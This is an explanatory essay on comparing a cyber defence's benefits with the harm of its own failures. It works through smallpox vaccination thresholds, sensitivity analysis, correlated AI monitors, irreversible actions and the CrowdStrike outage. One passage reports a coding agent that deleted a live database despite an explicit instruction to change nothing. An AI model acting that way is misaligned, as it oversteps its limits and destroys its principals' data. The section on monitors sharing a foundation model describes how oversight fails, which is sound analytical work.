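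Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003) published thresholds of this kind in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (*New England Journal of Medicine*). They wrote a set of attack scenarios and simulated the spread of smallpox with a model in which chance affects each outbreak. They took their estimates from outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War. In their baseline, no one was vaccinated before an attack, and after one, health officials would isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts. The expected deaths from smallpox or the vaccine ranged widely.

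| Scenario | Expected deaths with isolation and vaccination of contacts |
|---|---|
| Release from a laboratory | 7 |
| Infected people carry the virus | 19 |
| Attack on a building | 300 |
| Low-impact attack on an airport | 2,735 |
| High-impact attack on an airport | 54,729 |

Vaccinating everyone in the attacked region straight away would add little to this response. Vaccinating before the attack could do more, especially for health workers, whom an outbreak would hit disproportionately hard. Bozzette and colleagues estimated that the vaccine would kill 25 people if health workers nationwide received it in advance, and 482 if the public did too.

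Vaccinating health workers in advance would save lives on balance if the probability of a building attack exceeded 22%, or if the probability of a high-impact airport attack exceeded 0.2%. The vaccine would cause 25 deaths in either case, and dividing 25 by each threshold shows that the policy would save about 110 lives in the building attack and 12,500 in the airport attack. The airport threshold is about a hundred times lower because vaccination would save about a hundred times as many lives in that attack.

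The probability of an attack would have to be much higher to justify vaccinating the public. Adding the public to the programme would cause another 457 deaths and, at best, prevent all of the roughly 42,000 deaths that would remain in the worst airport attack. A rough calculation from these figures puts the break-even probability at about 1.1%, more than five times the threshold for health workers. Bozzette and colleagues concluded that the country should vaccinate health workers unless any attack was very unlikely, and the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely.

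The thresholds leave out non-fatal illness and the price of the programme, so they are not a full comparison. They do, however, replace a vague fear with a specific disagreement about how likely an attack is. Someone who puts the chance of a major airport attack at one in a thousand should oppose vaccinating health workers for that reason alone, and someone who puts it at one in a hundred should favour it.

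Individuals face a different calculation from governments. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* modelled an individual's choice and found that the probability of an attack influenced the result more than any other input. The second most influential input for the general public was how much worse a person considered smallpox than a serious reaction to the vaccine, and for health workers it was the risk of meeting an infected patient. Most of the public would probably decline the vaccine. Similar reasoning influenced the American decision in 1971 to stop routine childhood smallpox vaccination, though five years later the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that did not occur.

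### Where the inputs come from

An analyst can draw on experiments, records of past incidents and expert judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 22 specialists on the weaknesses of each source. Experiments on an AI system show whether it has an ability, but are a poor measure of how often anyone will use that ability to do harm. Incident records are patchy and biased towards what people choose to report. Experts struggle to give informed estimates without some data to start from.

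Records of cyberattacks are especially sparse. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, note that attackers mostly publicise their successes, while victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation and cannot report one they never noticed. An analyst also needs data on failed attacks, because the probability of success is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Figures more than a year old may be out of date.

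When no similar attack is on record, the analyst can break the attack into steps and estimate each one. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They break down the probability of success by the steps an attacker has to complete. They first estimate the risk from attackers without useful AI, then estimate how much each number would change if the attackers had AI of a given ability.

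The hospitals' 10% could come from such a model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten criminal groups each try to break in twice a year. Each attempt has a 10% chance of getting in. An intruder who gets in has a 20% chance of spreading undetected, and one who does has a 25% chance of causing damage that the backups cannot quickly repair. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of such damage per attempt, or about 10% a year over twenty attempts. Each percentage after the first must be estimated only for criminals who succeeded at the earlier steps. Criminals skilled enough to get in are probably better than average at avoiding detection, so an analyst who used the average for all criminals at each step would underestimate the risk.

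Murray and colleagues estimate the steps by asking experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, and then answer again. To check the expert review of their starting figures, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one person.

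The team's application of the method to nine kinds of cyberattack gives less reason for confidence. Of the 43 security experts it approached, nine accepted, and they estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues found that the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the number without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the starting value. For the other scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both estimated, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

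Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that recent and visible events can sway experts too.

Attack models cover only one side of the inequality. Murray and colleagues describe attackers in much more detail than defenders, and their method does not estimate the harm a defence might do. To estimate that harm, the hospitals could run the agent for some months without letting it disconnect anything, and count the harmful shutdowns it would have caused. But a few months without one would be weak evidence about an event that happens once in twenty years. If the true rate were 5% a year, the absence of harmful shutdowns would become surprising only after about sixty years of operation. The supplier could collect sixty years of data in one year from sixty customers, as long as their failures were independent.

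### Varying the inputs

Since every input is uncertain, the managers should find out which ones could change the decision. The simplest way is to change one input at a time, setting it to each end of its plausible range, and recalculate the break-even probability. The ranges here are also invented.

| Input | Favourable value | Break-even | Unfavourable value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of loss averted | 80% | 3.8% | 30% | 10% |
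| Loss from an attack | $100 million | 2.5% | $20 million | 12.5% |
| Wrongful shutdowns | 1% a year | 2.3% | 15% a year | 11.7% |
| Loss from a shutdown | $5 million | 2.5% | $60 million | 11.7% |
| Running cost | $0.3 million | 4.3% | $1 million | 6.7% |

When attacks have a 10% probability, no running cost in the range changes the decision, so arguing over it would be a poor use of the managers' time. Changing any of the other four inputs could at least remove the agent's advantage. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of test, sensitivity analysis, partly because it shows which errors matter less.

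Changing one input at a time can mislead when several are wrong at once. The break-even probability is 0.4% with every input at its favourable value and 167% with every input at its unfavourable value, in which case no attack probability could justify the agent. Neither extreme is likely, and some inputs move together, so their effects partly cancel out. For example, the loss from an attack and the loss from a wrongful shutdown both depend on how badly a hospital copes without its computers. If both double, the break-even point falls only from 5% to 4.2%.

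Analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation to vary several inputs at once. A computer picks a value for each input at random, with likelier values coming up more often, and calculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the agent prevents more harm than it causes is an estimate of the chance that buying it is the right decision. Murray and colleagues take all the values in a run from the same expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about one input stays pessimistic about the rest.

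The managers can also calculate how much better information about the attack probability is worth. Suppose they think the probability is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The average is still 10%, so they would buy the agent and expect to gain $1.5 million a year. If they could learn which figure was right before deciding, they would buy it only at 18%, where it gains $3.9 million, and avoid a loss of $0.9 million at 2%. Their expected gain would rise to $1.95 million. They should therefore pay up to $450,000 to learn the coming year's probability for certain, and less for a consultant's imperfect estimate.

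### When the attack probability is unknown

Often nobody can estimate the probability of an attack well enough to put it into the inequality. The break-even point is still useful, because the managers only need to decide whether the probability is above or below it. They may not know whether the true figure is 8% or 25%, but both are above the break-even point of 5%. A probability of 5% a year also means one attack every twenty years on average, which managers can compare with the experience of similar hospitals.

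An analyst can also work backwards from a decision to the probability that would justify it. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) did this in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, using surveys in which Americans would pay an average of $157 a year per household to remove traces of prescription drugs from drinking water. At the standard value of $10 million for preventing one death, that payment makes sense only if the traces kill about 1.6 people in 100,000 each year. That would be some 5,100 Americans, almost as many as died from injuries at work in 2017. The typical dose in drinking water is less than a thousandth of the smallest dose that has a medical effect, so a death toll of that size is hard to believe. An analyst can therefore judge the payment too high without knowing the true risk.

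The surveys also suggest that people deal badly with unknown probabilities when they have no such check. People who thought they were affected by BPA, a chemical in some plastic bottles, would pay $205 a year to remove the risk, those who thought they were not would pay $60, and those who were unsure would pay $174. Viscusi and colleagues regard the unsure group's response as an overreaction to ambiguity. A security team that buys every defence against a threat it does not understand may be making the same mistake.

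### False precision

An obvious objection is that this calculation gives guesses more authority than they deserve. A manager who reads "break-even 5%" may forget that someone invented or guessed every number behind it. More detail can make this worse. Several specialists in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that such poor data justified complex models, and the report warns of "a false sense of accuracy". Each new input also has to be related to the others, and going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be linked from ten to forty-five. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact figures for decisions at present.

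*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that a subjective probability states what an assessor believes, given what they know. It recommends also reporting how strong that knowledge is, so that decision-makers can judge whether to gather more data. The hospitals' analyst should therefore report that the break-even point is probably between 2% and 13%, that the best guess for attacks is 10%, and that little evidence supports either figure. Where data are poor, an estimate to the nearest factor of ten may be the most anyone can defend, but that can be enough when the threshold is 0.2% and the plausible probabilities are all above 2%.

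A decision made without numbers still relies on guesses. Managers who buy the agent because it "significantly" reduces risk assume that attacks are likely enough to justify its failures, but nobody can tell how likely they think attacks are or check later whether they were right. When the estimates are given as numbers, a manager who objects can identify the one they think is wrong. People who disagree about the size of a risk may also agree on how to rank the options, which is what the decision requires.

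The objection holds when competent experts' estimates of the attack probability fall on both sides of the break-even point. If one expert puts the probability at 2% and another at 20%, the managers cannot use a break-even point of 5% to decide whether to buy the agent, and averaging the two estimates would hide the disagreement. They would do better to pay for more evidence, or to start with the version that only recommends disconnections, which breaks even at a lower attack probability and is easier to abandon.

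## Testing for rare, correlated and irreversible failures

The break-even calculation assumed that no other hospitals would fail at the same time as these six. If the agent wrongly shuts down their network, ambulances can take patients to other hospitals nearby, which helps keep the loss to $20 million. Suppose instead that 200 hospital groups buy the same agent, and that every harmful shutdown comes from something they share, such as a faulty update. Each group still has a 5% chance of a shutdown in any year. But when the agent shuts down one group's network, it shuts down the other 199 too, so ambulances can't take patients to other hospitals nearby. The CrowdStrike update similarly disrupted hundreds of hospitals on the same morning.

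If that triples the loss per group to $60 million, the expected harm from shutdowns rises from $1 million to $3 million a year for each group, even though the agent fails no more often than before. The running cost brings the total to $3.5 million, which exceeds the $3 million in attack losses that the agent still prevents. Each group should now refuse an agent that was worth buying when only one group used it.

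The result depends on what proportion of the shutdowns are shared. If half of them are local, the total is $2.5 million and the agent is still worth buying. It is no longer worth buying when more than three-quarters are shared. A group cannot work out that proportion from its own records, because it also needs to know when and why the other customers had failures.

A record without shutdowns gives little reassurance. If all shutdowns are shared, 19 years out of 20 pass without one, and in each of those years every group appears to gain $2.5 million. The chance of ten such years in a row is about 60%. Pooling the customers' records does not help, because 200 customers who share a fault provide only one year of evidence about it each year.

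### Measuring the worst years

A steady trickle of small losses and an occasional disaster can have the same average loss. Expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, can be used to tell them apart. To calculate it for the worst 5% of years, an analyst ranks the possible years by their losses and averages the worst twentieth. The table shows the results for wrongful shutdowns across all 200 groups.

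| | Separate faults, $20 million per group | Shared fault, $20 million per group | Shared fault, $60 million per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $200 million | $200 million | $600 million |
| Expected shortfall (worst 5% of years) | about $340 million | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Chance of a year with no shutdown | almost none | 95% | 95% |

A shared fault can leave the average loss unchanged, but here it makes the worst years about twelve times as bad. Value at risk, a measure banks often use, would not show this. It is the loss exceeded only in the worst few per cent of years, and with a shared fault the 95% figure is zero because 95% of years have no shutdown.

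Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show the same weakness by simulating customer-service agents that could make irreversible payments. As they added human review and ways to undo mistakes, the value at risk fell below the researchers' limit of $2,500. The expected shortfall never fell below it, because a typical irreversible payment was about $80,000.

They also prove that a larger fleet of agents cannot dilute a shared fault. If the fault has probability *p* and costs each member *M*, then expected shortfall per member over the worst share *w* of cases cannot fall below

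p × M / w,

provided that *p* is no larger than *w*. For the hospitals this is 5% × $60 million / 5%, or $60 million per group, whether there are 200 groups or 2,000. In one of their simulations, a single agent needed $2,245 in reserve against bad outcomes. Each of 256 independent agents needed only $153, but each of 256 agents built on the same model needed $782. All these figures are illustrative, as Nagaraj and Lee stress, and the size of the gap depends on how strongly they assumed the agents' failures were linked.

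### Why copies of a monitor don't average out

A natural response to an unreliable defence is to have AI monitors watch it. Suppose the hospitals install several, each of which scores how suspicious the agent's actions look, and then average the scores. If the monitors' errors are independent, a high score from one tends to cancel a low score from another. If any two monitors' errors have correlation *r*, and a single monitor's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it scatters), the average of *N* monitors has error variance

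σ² × [(1 − r)/N + r].

Adding monitors shrinks only the part divided by *N*, so the variance never falls below *r* times that of a single monitor.

| Monitors | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% | 62% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 60% |

A hundred monitors with a correlation of 0.6 are less precise than two independent ones. Nagaraj and Lee apply this formula to AI monitors that share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. They call the result a "defensive monoculture". The formula is standard statistics, but they chose the correlation values themselves, so their results don't show how correlated real monitors are.

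Backup detectors have a similar problem. Suppose the hospitals' old software and the new agent each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1%. But suppose one attack in ten is unusually hard to spot, and each detector misses 55% of the hard attacks and 5% of the others. Each still misses 10% overall, yet both miss 3.25%. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the general rule for one AI model that produces a flaw and another that fails to notice it. Applied to two detectors, it becomes

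P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two tend to struggle with the same cases. Here it is 2.25 percentage points, more than twice the figure for independent misses.

The agent catches 90% of all attacks but only 67.5% of those that get past the old software, which are the only attacks where it adds any benefit.

The hospitals could measure the overlap by running a drill with imitation attacks. They would compare the agent's miss rate on the attacks that the old software missed with its miss rate on all the attacks. In this example the rates are 32.5% and 10%, a ratio of 3.25. A ratio of 1 would indicate that the two systems' misses are independent. The drill would test only for weaknesses that its designers had thought to include. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for AI systems that check each other's code, measured separately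 for each kind of flaw and again after every model update.

### Evidence on shared blind spots

Correlated failures were a problem in software before AI. Ghanem recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

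Two 2026 studies that Ghanem cites tested the same idea with programs written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models, write 48 versions of the original program. They again found many shared failures, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

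Combining models still helped in the study by Ron and colleagues, where a vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar errors, so correlated failures may become a bigger problem as models improve.

Ghanem's central claim is that models which write, defend and attack software fail together when they come from the same source. Ghanem calls this a hypothesis and ran no new experiment. The existing experiments mostly concern writing code, and a hospital intrusion detector and its backup might share more or fewer failures than two coding agents do. Still, given those experiments, a supplier who multiplies miss rates as if the detectors were independent should have to show that they are.

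Monitors' errors can also become correlated after installation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently, and that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each one is safe alone. A human reviewer who reads the agent's verdict before examining an alert may also adopt its mistake, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement first.

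### Making the defenders differ

Shared failures depend partly on how systems are designed. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, suggests that organisations could simply instruct AI systems used for development and defence not to repeat their designs and decisions exactly. This would be difficult with human programmers, who often copy code from the same places. However, Lohn also says that if AI writes a larger share of all code, it may reproduce one weakness more systematically than people would, and that AI systems tend to be open to the same kinds of manipulation.

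Using two different agents could make the hospitals' agent worth buying again. Suppose half of the 200 groups buy a second agent that shares no faults with the first. Each group still has a 5% chance of a shutdown, but half the country's hospitals stay open if one agent fails. If those hospitals can take enough patients to bring the loss back to $20 million, both agents are worth buying. At that loss, an agent is worthwhile until its chance of a shutdown reaches 12.5% a year, so the second could be considerably less reliable than the first.

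Coming from different suppliers is weak evidence that two models have different designs. Ghanem notes that suppliers often train on the same public data or adapt the same underlying model. They may also use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports growing evidence that weaknesses are spreading through the models in this way, so a varied collection of models may still share vulnerabilities.

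Tools that work differently from language models offer better protection against mistakes that the models share. For example, a program that uses fixed rules to check code for memory errors does not have a language model's tendencies. But it finds only the errors its rules cover, and it cannot check whether the specification itself is right.

The value of extra layers of defence depends on whether the layers fail independently. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) argues, using simplified models, that a small increase in the number or quality of defences may offset an exponential increase in independent attackers. For instance, if each layer independently lets through a tenth of attacks, one more layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. But if 2% of attacks exploit a weakness common to every layer, those attacks will get through however many layers there are.

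Failures can also spread between customers who have no fault in common, because an intruder who takes over the agent at one group might use it to break into others. If each takeover leads to 0.8 more on average, the outbreak dies out after about five groups. If each leads to two more, Nagaraj and Lee's model implies that an outbreak that takes hold will reach about 80% of the network, or 160 groups. Splitting the network into four isolated parts limits the outbreak to about 40 groups, unless the attacker breaks into several parts separately.

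### Actions that nobody can undo

Detection normally limits harm by giving someone time to intervene. Nagaraj and Lee argue that it cannot limit irreversible harm at all. In their example, an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 occurs in about 0.59% of an agent's tasks. That alone adds nearly $30,000 to the average loss over the worst 1% of tasks (the expected shortfall), far above the $2,500 limit. Only prevention reduces this figure, which means making the harmful action impossible, for example by withholding the permission it requires.

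The result assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible act, and it follows almost by definition from that assumption. Nagaraj and Lee concede that if review can block some of these acts, it can partly replace prevention. On their illustrative figures, it would have to block about 98% of them to meet the limit. The result is therefore better read as a requirement that reviewers act before the harm is done and almost never miss. Even a small miss rate matters at scale. In another of their examples, review leaves a 0.066% chance of an irreversible loss per session, or about 660 losses in a million sessions.

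For the hospitals, this means separating the agent's powers by how easily staff can reverse them. Staff can reconnect an office computer in minutes. If the agent deletes files it has flagged as infected, recovery depends on the backups, and nobody can undo an injury to a patient whose monitor stopped working. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The data survived because the platform had kept a copy. Afterwards the company separated test data from live data and improved its ability to recover data, which gave better protection than another instruction would have.

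Attackers also cause irreversible harm. Once an intruder has copied patient records, disconnecting the computer does not undo the theft, so an agent that detects theft slowly prevents little of the loss. This is a reason to let the agent act within seconds, but only in ways that staff can reverse. Nagaraj and Lee add that better detection may push attackers towards acts that detectors cannot stop in time. Their proof assumes that an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between these acts and ones that detectors can stop, whereas a real attacker might give up or choose another victim.

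### Errors in the risk assessment

Each of these tests produces a number, and the reasoning behind the number may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of a catastrophe if the analysis is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound analysis, the full probability is

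P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 if it is flawed and 1 in a million if it is sound. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, of which 10 in a million comes from the chance that the analysts made a mistake.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

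A risk estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, the model or the calculation. If a hospital analyst treats failures that share a cause as independent, the mistake is in the model, and correct arithmetic will not fix the estimate.

The most extreme claims need the largest correction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The collider may well be perfectly safe, but no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

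Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of a flawed analysis should raise an extremely low risk estimate, even though the flaw could have overstated the risk, because nearly every alternative estimate is higher. The same possibility should lower an extremely high estimate and hardly change a moderate one, such as the hospitals' 5% chance of a shutdown.

The same correction applies to the threat. Suppose one analysis puts a catastrophic attack at 1 in a million and another puts a catastrophic failure of the defence at 1 in a billion, so the defence appears a thousand times safer than the threat. If both analyses have the flaw rates above, the corrected risks are about 11 and 10 in a million, and the advantage nearly disappears. The choice then depends less on the stated probabilities than on which analysis is more trustworthy.

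A second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there is a 1 in a million chance that both are, and the overall risk falls from 11 in a million back to about 1 in a million. Two consultants who use the same data or the same AI model provide much less protection.

### Catastrophe on both sides

People disagree about how to use even sound estimates. Maximising expected value means choosing the option with the smallest average loss, counting every cost. Precautionary rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or forbid actions that might cause a disaster. The table compares total losses across the 200 groups, including the agent's running cost. Wrongful shutdowns affect all the groups together but cost only $20 million per group. Attacks either strike groups separately or hit all of them at once, one year in ten.

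| | Average year | Worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attacks, no agent | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Separate attacks, with agent | $0.7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Simultaneous attacks, no agent | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Simultaneous attacks, with agent | $0.7 billion | $4.5 billion |

Expected value favours deploying the agent whether attacks are separate or simultaneous. A rule that minimises expected shortfall favours deploying it only when they are simultaneous. A rule against deploying anything that could cause a disaster excludes it in both cases, which leaves the hospitals exposed to the years with $10 billion in losses.

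That last rule fails because refusing a defence is also a choice with consequences. Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad is more consistent, but it gives no answer when the worst outcomes are equally bad. If a defence lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 30 in 10,000 to 20 but adds 5 in 10,000 of its own, the total risk with the defence is 25 in 10,000. Someone who refuses to cause any catastrophe must reject the defence and accept the higher risk of 30 in 10,000.

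The case for departing from expected value is strongest when a loss would do damage that the estimates leave out. If a year with $4.5 billion in losses would also bankrupt hospitals or destroy public trust, the average understates the harm. Analysts should include that damage in the loss where they can, as in the earlier calculation that tripled the loss per group. Adding a precautionary penalty afterwards would count it twice. A limit on expected shortfall makes more sense when nobody can estimate the further damage, or when nobody could recover from it.

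*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on small chances of very large disasters. It compares the risk from advanced AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which engineers had warned about before launch without large trials to draw on. The paper argues that rough expert estimates have to suffice when doing nothing is just another option. It also considers the "Pascal's mugging" objection, that if tiny probabilities matter, someone could block almost any action by describing a large enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

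That answer is of little use when the claimed probability really is tiny, and both sides can make such claims when a defence is compared with its threat. A supplier can describe an attack that destroys every hospital, and an opponent can describe a defensive agent that does the same. The fairest response is to require equally good evidence for each claim and to be suspicious of a decision that depends on a remote possibility on one side only. In the example of 30 and 25 in 10,000, the difference is probably smaller than the error in either estimate. If the threat allows time, a small, reversible trial may be better than either full deployment or refusal.

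### When the defence's failures should dominate

Six conditions make a defence's own failures more likely to outweigh the threat. The table gives the point at which each condition alone would make the original agent for the six hospitals no longer worth buying.

| Condition | Effect | Point of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Rare threat | The defence seldom has anything to prevent | Attack probability below 5% a year |
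| Constant exposure | The defence runs every day, so it has many chances to fail | Wrongful shutdowns above 12.5% a year |
| Wide authority | One mistake affects more people or machines | Loss per shutdown above $50 million |
| Shared components | Those who could help fail at the same time | More than three-quarters of shutdowns shared, at triple the loss |
| Irreversible action | Staff cannot limit the damage afterwards | One shutdown in ten does permanent harm worth over $320 million |
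| Weak effect on the threat | Most of the original loss remains | Less than 30% of the loss averted |

A defence can also fail the comparison when several estimates worsen together, even if none of the changes would reverse the decision alone. Suppose attacks have a probability of 8%, the agent averts half the loss, and wrongful shutdowns have a probability of 7% and cost $25 million each. The agent would then prevent $2 million a year in expected losses, while its expected harm and running costs would total $2.25 million.

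## Automated detection and response in cyber defence

Security software like CrowdStrike's runs all day on the computers it protects, can stop almost any program on them, and comes from a supplier that thousands of organisations share. These are three of the conditions that make a defence's own failures more likely to outweigh the threat. A buyer can't simply remove these conditions, because the software needs deep access and frequent updates to work.

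### What the software does

A typical product installs a small program, called a sensor, on each computer. The sensor records which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact. It compares this activity with descriptions of known attacks, and often uses machine learning models to estimate whether unfamiliar behaviour is malicious. If a program looks dangerous enough, the product can block it before it runs. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) gives quarantining a machine, dividing up the network and ending a process as examples of ways to contain an attack already under way. Some products also restore files that an attack has altered.

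To block a program in time, the sensor usually needs a component in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and every other program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that its kernel component can stop malware from being written to disk, and that it loads early in start-up to catch malware that does the same. But if kernel code tries to read memory that it shouldn't, the whole machine can crash, whereas Windows would only close an ordinary program that did so.

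The software also has to keep up with attackers. CrowdStrike sends new detection rules to its sensors as data files, so it doesn't have to change the sensor's code for each new kind of attack. This gets new rules to customers quickly, including any faulty ones.

### The update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike introduced the fault that caused its outage in February 2024, when it added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. A definition file listed 21 inputs that the new rules could examine, but the sensor supplied only 20.

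Nobody noticed the missing 21st value because the test rules had a wildcard in that position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look it up. The developers ran 12 automated test cases, all with the wildcard, and the new feature also passed a stress test. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard and caused no trouble.

On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st position. An automatic validator had checked them against the definition file, which specified 21 values, and approved them. The sensor on customers' machines then looked for the 21st value in a list of 20. It had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list, so it tried to read an invalid memory address and Windows crashed.

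CrowdStrike attributes the outage to the mismatch, the missing check and the failure to test without the wildcard. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join these three causes, since fixing any one of them would have prevented the outage. It was also a common-cause failure, because the validator looked like a separate safeguard but relied on the same wrong definition as the rules it checked.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many machines that had already crashed could not download the correction, because each time they restarted, the kernel component read the same file and crashed them again. Staff often had to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need to find and type in a long recovery key. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

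The 8.5 million machines in Microsoft's estimate were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in computer outages, estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That figure omits smaller companies and the rest of the world. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for its detection rules and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

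The faulty rules that caused the outage were separate from Falcon's machine learning models, though the outage is often cited in arguments about AI. It is good evidence about the danger of privileged software that updates everywhere at once, but not about whether an AI agent can judge which computers to disconnect.

### Comparing the outage with an attack

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 is an obvious comparison. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) puts the damage at over $10 billion. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its makers provided no way to recover the files, so paying the ransom was useless. It first reached many Ukrainian businesses through an update to their accounting software, after the attackers broke into the supplier's systems. It then spread by itself across company networks and out of Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000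 servers.

On these figures, the outage cost about half as much as NotPetya, one of the most expensive cyberattacks on record. The real difference may be smaller, because the NotPetya estimate covers the whole world and the outage estimate covers only large American companies. A faulty defence can evidently cost billions of dollars, as a major attack can. The outage was easier to recover from, since it left most customers' data intact.

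Two events are too few to estimate how often either kind of loss occurs. If security software caused one outage like this every ten years, the average cost would be $0.54 billion a year. To offset that cost, the software would have to prevent one attack on the scale of NotPetya about every 18 years. If the outage actually cost twice the Parametrix figure, the software would have to prevent one such attack about every nine years.

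Security software may well do better than that, but nobody can check directly, because the alert from a blocked attack doesn't show what the attack would have done next. Most intrusions would have done little damage, but one in many thousands might have become another NotPetya. Anyone who counts only visible losses will therefore underrate the software. A supplier that counts every blocked attempt will overrate it, because most of those attempts would have done little damage anyway. Insurance claims from similar companies with and without the software would be better evidence, though companies that buy it probably also take more care in other ways.

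### The worm that removed a worm

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was copying itself from machine to machine through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had already published a fix, but many people had not installed it. About a week later somebody released a second worm, Welchia, that entered through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's fix and restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to delete itself the following year.

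To find more machines, Welchia sent short messages to huge numbers of addresses to see which would answer, and this traffic clogged the networks it was meant to protect. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September it forced the State Department to shut down its system for checking visa applicants.

Welchia caused harm because so many machines were acting at once. Removing Blaster from one computer and installing the fix would have helped, at least if the owner had agreed. An author testing Welchia on a few machines might have seen nothing wrong. Welchia also had no operator who could stop it when the networks began to slow down.

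A commercial agent has its owner's permission and an off switch, but its actions can still cause harm in combination. If the six hospitals' agent responded to one alert by scanning every device for signs of infection, the scans could overload the network even if each was harmless by itself. Multiplying the estimated harm from a single action by the number of actions would miss this risk.

### Accuracy against resistance to deception

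Defences that use machine learning have a further weakness, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the accuracy-robustness tradeoff. These systems make predictions from patterns in data, and attackers can imitate or disrupt those patterns. Developers can make a system harder to fool by preventing it from relying on the patterns that are easiest to manipulate. But some of those patterns are useful, so the hardened system makes more mistakes on ordinary cases.

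A spam filter, for example, can treat everyday words that are common in genuine emails but missing from advertisements as a sign that a message is genuine. Spammers who learn this can paste a page of such words below their advertisement. A filter that ignores these words will resist the trick, but it will probably block more genuine email because it has lost a good way of recognising it.

The problem is harder for antivirus software because malware keeps changing. According to CSET, developers can supervise the software closely and harden it against deception, but this makes it worse at detecting new malware. Attackers can look for whichever weakness the developer has chosen to accept. CSET recommends combining several systems, including some that do not use machine learning, and limiting the damage a fooled system can do.

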